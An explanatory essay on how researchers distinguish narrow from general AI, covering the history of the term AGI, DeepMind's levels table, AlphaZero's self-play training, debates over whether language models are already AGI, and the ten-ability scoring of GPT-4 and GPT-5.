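# Narrow and General AI: How the Line Is Drawn, and Whether a Human-Level System That Stops Improving Is on the General Side

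## What "narrow", "general" and "improving" mean

Researchers usually classify artificial intelligence (AI) systems as narrow or general. A narrow system performs well only on one task or a few closely related ones, as a chess program does. A general system performs well across a wide range of different tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general system at about human level or above. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. Some also require the system to be able to learn new things or make itself more capable.

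Those extra requirements matter most for a human-level system that stops improving. Suppose a company installs a system that does any desk job as well as a trained adult, including keeping the books, drafting contracts, writing software and answering customers. A year later it does all of this as well as before, but no better. Some definitions count it as a general intelligence, while others would not have counted it even when it was installed. Much also depends on what "no better" means, since a system that has learned the habits of two hundred new customers may be no more capable at anything else.

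### Where the words come from

Many writers treat "weak AI" and "strong AI" as synonyms for narrow and general AI, but the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, originally used the terms for two views of what a computer program can be. The weak view holds that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and the strong view holds that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. Searle attacked only the strong view. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols, until his written answers looked like a native speaker's although he understood no Chinese. His main example of a real program, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. That program was narrow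 by any account, but the claim that it understood the stories was still a claim of strong AI, because Searle's distinction did not depend on the range of tasks a program could do.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would affect the military balance. He used it for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Unlike Searle, he did not require the systems to be conscious. His definition also leaves out self-improvement. He did discuss AI systems working as engineers on their own improvement, but as something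 likely to follow once they reached human level.

The term did not spread from there. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI and thought their provisional title, "Real AI", too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions in "2002 or so", and that Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss, another AI developer, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the phrase together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, credits Legg alone, puts the date at 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's work. Goertzel and Pennachin passed over "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much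 the same thing, because Searle had already given it another meaning. Its opposite, "weak", also seemed an unfair word for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

The new term "AGI" was meant to move research away from projects like Deep Blue. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction by researchers who felt that colleagues working on single tasks, such as games, had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Pei Wang writes in his introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), that many of these researchers saw AGI as the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from problem-specific work. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative"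 for everyone whose work it excluded. "General" described a research programme before anyone tried to measure it as a property, which may be partly why nobody settled how much breadth it required.

The meaning of AGI has changed since then. By Mitchell's account, common definitions dropped physical tasks as robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, describes a parallel shift towards measurable and practical criteria, with more weight on performance in human jobs and less on agency, self-improvement and the ability to handle any new task. The desk worker in the puzzle fits this later meaning, but Gubrud's definition would also have required it to run the mine.

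### How developers train a language model and then freeze it

People ordinarily learn as they work, so a capable employee who learned nothing in a year would be a rare medical case. This is much less unusual in AI because of how developers build language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its output depends on the input text and on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. During training, software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding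 helpful answers or correct solutions, which also shifts the weights.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that a system trained on what appears to be a single task, predicting the next word, need not be narrow. He says that doing this task well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering it opens up an indefinite range of other things that a user can ask for.

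Developers eventually stop training a model, fix its weights and release it. The model is then frozen, meaning that use no longer changes its weights. Its context still varies. This is the text the model receives with a request, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far, and it lasts only until the session ends. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and they think robust behaviour will also require acquiring new knowledge and skills over time and retaining them. Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, adds that the model's structure stays fixed too. People adapt it to new work by rewording the request, by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or by retrieval (fetching documents into the context), and in Kriuk's view each of these reintroduces human choices.

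A product, however, also includes a harness, the software around the model that passes it observations and controls what it can keep between steps. If the harness saves notes at the end of one session and loads them into the next, the system retains information even though the model's weights have not changed. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, built-in tools included, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the components. They concede the awkward result that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Anyone asking whether an AI has improved over the year therefore has to specify whether they mean the model or the system.

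### Four things that "improving" can mean

Suppose the office system is processing a hundred invoices from one client and works out, at the tenth, that this client writes the month before the day. It reads the remaining ninety correctly. This is in-task adaptation, which means improving within one session by using information from that session, without keeping anything afterwards. A frozen model can do this because the earlier invoices are in its context. When the same client sends a new batch next month, the system will have to work out the date format again.

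A system capable of persistent learning keeps what it learned in one session and uses it in later ones, whether it stores it in weights, in notes or elsewhere. The term covers both a one-line note about date formats and a skill that takes weeks of practice, and a system that can manage the first may not be able to manage the second. Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties, and the kinds of learning they list include learning by watching others, by practice and from the consequences of one's actions. In their account, a system that recalls old facts perfectly but cannot update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in new facts and then loses them has a memory problem.

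Self-improvement means that a system raises its own general ability, or builds a more able successor, without human researchers. A system would be improving itself if it redesigned its own training so that the next version reasoned better about contracts, code and clients' date formats alike. Learning one client's date format is not enough, however long the system remembers it, because it doesn't make the system better at contracts or code.

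Finally, the developers may train a better model themselves and replace the old one with it. The product keeps its name and customers will say it has improved, but the original system has not changed. The line between replacement and self-improvement blurs once AI systems do part of the research. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, treats the distinction as a matter of degree and scores how much of the work of proposing, implementing and checking each change the system did on its own.

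None of these implies the others. A system could keep learning about its clients for a decade while its general ability stayed flat. A frozen model with no notes could, at least in principle, design a better successor in a single long session. So "a year later it is no better" can describe very different machines, including one that starts every morning from the same blank state and one that knows the office thoroughly but whose general ability has stopped rising. A plateaued system is one that has reached human level and whose general ability no longer rises. This definition leaves open whether the system still learns in the everyday sense and whether its developers will soon replace it.

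### Why "general" and "human-level" are different ideas

Generality concerns the range of things a system can do, and human level concerns how well it does them compared with people. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI also put performance and generality on separate axes. But generality still depends partly on performance, because DeepMind defines it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches "a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Lowering that threshold can therefore make the same system count as more general.

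A mind could also be weaker than a human one and still highly general. Human beings have a broad capacity to learn things for which they have no instinct, as well as specialized abilities that evolved for walking, throwing and outwitting one another. An artificial mind might have the broad capacity without the specialized abilities. It might be slower or clumsier than a person at almost everything, yet still be able to take up bookkeeping, chemistry and chess without anyone having prepared it for them. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". It is hard to say how far generality can be separated from human-level ability, because people have mostly had one clear example of general intelligence to study, their own, and they cannot tell from a single example which of its features have to go together.

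Generality can also be a matter of degree. Goertzel treats it this way, and he finds the word "general" problematic because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised DeepMind's scheme for allowing only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five grades based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

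"Human-level" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page from a group that studies the future of AI, starts with AI that can do approximately everything a human can, then lists what this definition leaves open. It doesn't specify which abilities count. People usually mean the economically valuable ones, but sometimes they mean a smaller set, such as the ability to do AI research. It also doesn't specify how complete the match must be, though it would be odd to withhold the label because a few diners still prefer human waiters. A harder question is how good the work must be. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. If they don't count as human-level, machines could replace all human workers without ever reaching human level. If they do count, it is unclear where to draw the line, since buyers already prefer many machine-made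 products to handmade ones. The definition also leaves out cost. A system that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year wouldn't replace any workers, but it would matter a great deal to anyone worried about what such a system might do.

Which people to compare with is a further difficulty. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists it first among its reasons for thinking that "human-level" cannot serve as a theoretical definition. Those who want to run tests have to choose someone, and they choose differently:

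| Source | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | A well-educated adult |
| Expert surveys that AI Impacts describes | Human workers, whom machines must beat at every task on both quality and price |

Choosing which people to compare a system with still leaves open how many of them it must outperform. Burnell and colleagues measure ten mental faculties, and a system might outscore half of their sample on all ten, or 99 per cent of it. People might call either system human-level in conversation. AI Impacts warns that a machine at least as good as people at every skill will in practice be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" system may look thoroughly superhuman. Gubrud reached much the same conclusion in 1997, arguing that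 a machine with human intelligence would not tire and would have immediate access to databases and fast calculation.

The puzzle about the office system avoids some of this by specifying the tasks (desk jobs) and the people (trained adults), but it leaves the cost open.

### Three criteria for calling a system general

Definitions of AGI use one or more of three criteria, and many combine them. Gubrud's definition, for instance, is mostly about what a machine can replace, but it also mentions acquiring knowledge.

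Under the capability criterion, a system is general because of what it can do now. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many count as "most".

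Under the learning criterion, a system is general only if it can acquire skills it was not prepared for. Wang recalls writing with Goertzel in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but must have the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is related.

Under the self-improvement criterion, a system is general only if it keeps improving its general ability on its own. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a scale of this kind, which reserves the label AGI for systems that show "sustained, autonomous self-improvement". Broadly capable assistants rank below AGI on this scale, as do agents that plan, learn and adapt across many domains.

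## AlphaZero and ChatGPT in DeepMind's table of narrow and general systems

In 2023 eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed a table that sorts AI systems by breadth and performance. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024) bases the idea on the levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a common way to discuss progress on self-driving cars. The researchers wanted a similar way to discuss progress towards AGI, instead of a single threshold.

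The table has two columns and six rows. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance. The examples below are a selection from the table.

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
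| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
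| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would, for example, compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. This can make a level harder to reach than it sounds. Most adults play chess badly or not at all, so a program that beats half of all adults may still lose to nearly everyone in a chess club. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some.

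Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate, and a few look odd. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great Go players, but both programs are in the 99th-percentile row. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is in the top row because it does this better than the world's leading scientists.

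Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level (Level 2). At most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, the models were Emerging. That made them "Emerging AGI", the lowest grade of general AI. The same models also appear in the narrow column at Level 2, for essays and simple code alone, so a system's place in the table depends partly on which of its abilities are rated. A September 2025 revision kept these 2023 ratings, which do not cover current models.

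### Six principles behind the table

Morris and colleagues drew up six principles after reviewing nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas. The first is to define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a general system need not be conscious or think as people do. The second is to consider both breadth and performance. The third is to judge systems on cognitive tasks. AGI also requires what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. It doesn't require a robot body, though having one would make a system more general.

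The fourth principle is to judge a system by its potential, so one that could do a lawyer's job counts as able to do it even if the law forbids anyone to use it that way. Fifth, the test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if this makes them harder to score automatically. Finally, the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as an endpoint.

Self-improvement is not among these principles. Morris and colleagues mention it as something that some people fear an AGI might do. They also expect that a system able to learn new skills may move up the levels faster. But a system's rating depends on its current performance, so the office system that stopped improving would keep its rating as long as its scores held up against those of skilled adults.

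### How AlphaZero learned to play

AlphaZero is a good test of the table because it became superhuman largely by playing against itself. DeepMind introduced it in late 2017 as a program that could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules alone. Earlier champions, such as the chess program Stockfish, relied on features of a position that human experts had chosen, like king safety and pawn structure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) explains that AlphaZero replaced this handmade knowledge with a neural network, a function with adjustable weights like those of a language model.

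The network takes in a board position and outputs a set of move probabilities, p, and a number, v. The probabilities indicate how promising each move looks, and v estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. Its search favours moves that it has not yet tried often, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to positions with a high estimated value. The search then produces its own set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it explored each move. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, z.

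Training then adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce the following quantity, known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the network was about the result. Suppose it gave a position a value of 0.6 and the player then lost. The error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, and the adjustment lowers the estimate for that position and others like it. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities were from those of the search. If the network gave a move a 10 per cent chance and the search gave it 60 per cent, the adjustment raises the network's figure. The third term discourages very large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly.

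AlphaZero gets stronger because its search and its network improve each other. By looking ahead, the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. In the earliest games, the only reliable information is the final result, but that is enough to start learning from because a checkmate counts as a win even when both players are moving at random.

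Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported these results from the full evaluation:

| Game | Training time | When it overtook an earlier champion | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Shogi | About 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2 per cent of games against Elmo |
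| Go | About 13 days | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours | Won 61 per cent of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The 2017 paper had put the Go crossover at 8 hours. The times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games while another 64 trained the networks. AlphaZero won at chess while examining far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 60,000 a second against roughly 60 million, and relied on its network to pick out the ones worth examining.

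### Why AlphaZero is still narrow

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Until then, programmers had built strong programs for one game at a time. AlphaZero used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, even though shogi has far more possible positions than chess (about 10⁷¹ against 10⁴⁷).

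However, only the learning algorithm was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting each time from random weights. The copy that beat Stockfish had not been trained on Go, and its skill at chess would have been no use there. Each trained copy was therefore a narrow system, like Deep Blue.

The algorithm is also limited to tasks with exact rules, so that it can play millions of games against itself, and a clear result at the end of each game. Silver and colleagues thought it might be able to master any game of perfect information, in which both players can see everything relevant. But work such as bookkeeping and contract drafting doesn't end in a win, draw or loss. People also extended AlphaZero to each new game by choosing the game, deciding how to represent its board and moves, and starting a new round of training.

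AlphaZero improved enormously without human help but stayed narrow, because each copy got better at only one game. Improving without human help is therefore not enough to make a system general. This is consistent with the self-improvement criterion, which requires a system's general ability to rise. But a definition based on self-improvement has to specify which abilities must improve, including how broad they must be.

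The 2023 version of ChatGPT could discuss contract law, suggest a recipe and correct a French essay, all with the same weights. Those weights were frozen, so it could adapt only within a session. Morris and colleagues still put it in the general column because of its breadth. AlphaZero was also frozen in its final matches, where Silver and colleagues tested the fully trained networks. The two systems differed in breadth because ChatGPT had trained on text about almost everything people write about, while each copy of AlphaZero had trained on a single game.

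### Is learning a process or a capability?

The first and third principles seem to conflict. Morris and colleagues want to judge capabilities rather than processes, but they call the ability to learn new tasks one of the "key prerequisites" of generality, and learning sounds like a process. They include it because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it.

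The two principles are compatible if learning is an ability that examiners can test like any other. Suppose they invent a card game, give the rules and an hour of practice to an AI system and to a sample of adults, and compare how well each plays. They don't need to know whether the system changed its weights, wrote itself notes or kept the practice games in its context. Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework shares several authors with the levels of AGI, treat learning this way, assessing what a system can accomplish without prescribing how. They also acknowledge large gaps in the existing tests of learning, so examiners would have to build many of the tests themselves.

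A frozen model's result depends heavily on how long the test lasts. The model may pass if the test takes an hour, because the rules and practice games stay in its context. If the examiners return a week later and expect it to remember the game, it will fail unless its harness has saved something. Morris and colleagues require a system to learn new skills but do not specify how long it must keep them, so two teams could apply the table to the same frozen model and disagree about whether it belongs in the general column.

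It is also unclear how strict the learning requirement is. In its section on testing for AGI, "Levels of AGI" leaves open whether a general system must always be able to do certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones. If learning is one task among many, a system could fail it completely and still be Competent AGI, because it only has to perform well on most tasks. If learning is compulsory, the same system would not be general at all. The first reading is close to a pure capability criterion, and the second adds the learning criterion to it.

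### How much breadth is enough?

Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks should be in the test or how many of them a system must pass. They give 90 per cent as an example but do not adopt it as a rule. They expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent.

The choice of tasks could matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose a system must perform at the Competent level on 90 per cent of tasks, and it does so on 870 out of 1,000. It fails. If the examiners then add 400 tasks of kinds that it already does well, the same system passes, with 1,270 out of 1,400, or just over 90 per cent.

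Kriuk raises a related objection to definitions based on counting tasks. A very large collection of narrow abilities could come close to satisfying such a definition without being what anyone meant by general intelligence. The best answer in the levels paper is what Morris and colleagues call a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system has not reached a given level by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot. A bundle of a thousand specialised programs would probably fail when testers added a task that none of the programs was built for. But such a benchmark rewards systems for handling tasks they weren't prepared for, which is close to what the learning criterion requires.

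Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object instead to having only two columns, because forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. A specialised system may cause serious problems in its own field but is unlikely to affect many sectors at once. They rate four systems on their own scale of generality, which runs from G.0 to G.5.

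| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
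| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

This scale separates cases that DeepMind's table groups together. Morris and colleagues would class a fully self-driving car as narrow, like a chess program. But driving combines many tasks, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo's car one grade above AlphaGo. They did not rate AlphaZero, but by their descriptions, a copy trained only on chess would be at G.1, and a system combining all three copies might reach G.2.

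The objection applies more to the table than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. Grades are more informative than two columns, but someone still has to decide what counts as a separate domain and how well a system must perform to have mastered it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not attach percentiles to their grades. Their top grade is also very hard to reach, since no individual person can do every human cognitive task.

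A threshold may be impossible to locate exactly even when everyone agrees that a system has crossed it. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of chess. Nobody can name the day computers began to play at human level, but that day had certainly passed by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

### Are broad language models already AGI?

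In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of that year would one day count as the first examples of AGI. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, the models were general because they covered many topics, tasks and languages, could work with images and sound as well as text, and could follow instructions for new tasks.

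The argument depends mostly on the last of these abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not think that training a system on many tasks makes it general, because it is still limited to tasks its engineers had in mind, whereas a language model can attempt anything a user can describe. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Requiring this ability is a version of the learning criterion, but in-context learning can satisfy it, so the model doesn't have to remember the new word the next day.

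They admitted that the models invented citations, made mistakes in simple arithmetic and were not qualified to practise law or medicine. Morris and colleagues, who discuss the essay in their paper, see this as the main difficulty. They agree that generality is crucial but think performance matters too, so a model whose code is not reliably correct has not done enough. They place this view of AGI at their Emerging level. Much of the disagreement is therefore over where on the scale the label "AGI" should begin. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected the claim more firmly and likened it to a 1960s prediction that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

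In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego took up the argument again in an essay in Nature. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about it for the university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They argue that it doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of everything, since nobody has that. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain, surpass human ability or have a body, and they consider autonomy separate from intelligence.

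Chen and colleagues propose judging language models as we judge people, using three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They conclude that current models meet the first two tiers, and that this is enough because we don't ask more of individual people.

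Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that high test scores are weak evidence of general ability. Developers may train a model on the test questions or very similar material, and the model may then do badly when conditions change slightly. They cite a study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate even when essential information was missing, which suggests that the models were not using that information as a doctor would. This is a serious problem for the comparison with people, because when a person passes a law exam, we can usually assume that they know other things about the law. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had themselves warned that this assumption is unsafe for a model tuned to the exam.

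Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone cannot establish general intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even when the photograph was new to them, but few would credit them with flexible reasoning. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently.

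These examples support a weaker conclusion than Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw. Researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by also looking at how they behaved when the evidence was poor. A broader test would have caught it without anyone inspecting the models' inner workings. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that if a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, the test needs amending. So the objection is a good reason to distrust existing tests, but not to stop judging systems by their capabilities.

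The history of the term only partly supports another charge, that Chen and colleagues have watered down the original meaning of AGI, which emphasised flexibility and coping with novelty. Two meanings go back to the same small circle of researchers. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires systems to have a reasonable degree of autonomy and to learn to solve problems that they didn't know about when they were created. But Morris and colleagues report that Legg and Goertzel popularised the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which is much closer to what Chen and colleagues have in mind.

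The reply is weakest where it lists what models cannot do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to trouble with long tasks, a lack of persistent goals and dependence on human help, and they play down AI proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were obscure. They were describing the models of early 2026, and AI systems have since solved some famous problems. Even so, success in mathematics doesn't establish competence elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, cautions against inferring broad abilities from excellent results on one type of task, or a lack of general intelligence from surprising errors alone.

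One way to get better evidence is to test abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* takes this approach because a system may get through a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks, and it gives GPT-5 a separate score for each ability.

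## GPT-5: a human test battery and a zero for lasting memory

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted tests psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. Both models scored zero at storing new memories. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, who had rejected the 2023 claim that language models were already AGI, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in the theory of human intelligence behind the tests.

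### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Researchers built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists, by giving many tests to the same people and looking for scores that rise and fall together. People who know many unusual words, for example, also tend to read difficult passages well, which suggests that vocabulary and reading tests draw on a shared ability. As Fourati explains in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), the theory has three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top. Most major IQ tests now follow it. The essay *Continual Learning* points out that the theory describes which scores go together without explaining why, but still calls it the most useful summary of a century of research.

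Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
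| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
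| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58, and its summary listed 5 points for working memory. The detailed results for working memory added up to only 4, and the project's web page now gives a total of 57. In August 2026 that page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models had no official score.

Most people would also fall short of 100. Full marks for induction, for example, require reaching the 90th percentile of a human population on a pattern-finding test. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score means mastering everything in the battery, which is more than they would expect of a typical graduate.

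### What the memory tests require

In the storage tests, testers must present information in one session and ask about it in a new one, and they must switch off external tools such as internet search. Most of these tests also require the system to take in 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences between the two sessions.

Four of the ten points are for linking previously unrelated things. A tester might introduce several fictional people and later ask which one is the botanist. Or a user might mention a new body weight, and a week later the system should use it, unprompted, to calculate the user's body mass index. Another task is to learn a named procedure for cleaning up a dataset and carry it out on request. Three points are for remembering the gist of a story, a film or a past conversation. The last three are for exact recall, such as reproducing a limerick or a circuit diagram,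 or naming at least 90 per cent of the words on a list.

Neither model scored any points for lasting memory, as one would expect of a model with fixed weights and no other system attached. GPT-5 can use a phone number while the number is in its context, but that counts as working memory in the tests, and the number is not available in a new session.

The zero is more debatable for ChatGPT, the product people used. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* noted in August 2025 that ChatGPT already had a form of memory. The rule against external tools gives internet search as its example and does not settle whether a product's own saved notes count as a tool. *Continual Learning* also criticizes the paper for giving little detail on how testers arrived at individual scores.

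### How can a system be 90 per cent general and remember nothing?

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still score zero for storing memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Because storage is worth 10 points, this system must have full marks for everything else. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10, or 90. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, as in (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0. The minimum, or lowest score, is also zero. By comparison, a system that scores 90 per cent at everything would get 90 on all three measures.

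| Rule | Nine abilities at 100, memory storage at 0 | All ten abilities at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 90 |

By the ordinary average, both systems are nearly general. By the other two rules, the one without memory is not general at all.

However, the rule affects only how close to AGI a system appears to be. Under all three rules, the score reaches 100 only when every ability does, and the definition requires 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition the same way and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass, because their abilities are so uneven. The definition therefore requires persistent learning as well as present capability. It does not require self-improvement, and Hendrycks and colleagues list "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research without people, as a separate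 kind of system.

Fourati objects to the ordinary average because it allows great strength in one ability to make up for the complete absence of another. In people, abilities depend on each other, since reasoning draws on working memory and learning relies on long-term memory. Fourati uses a formula that covers all three rules:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p determines how much the low ones matter. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the result over all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

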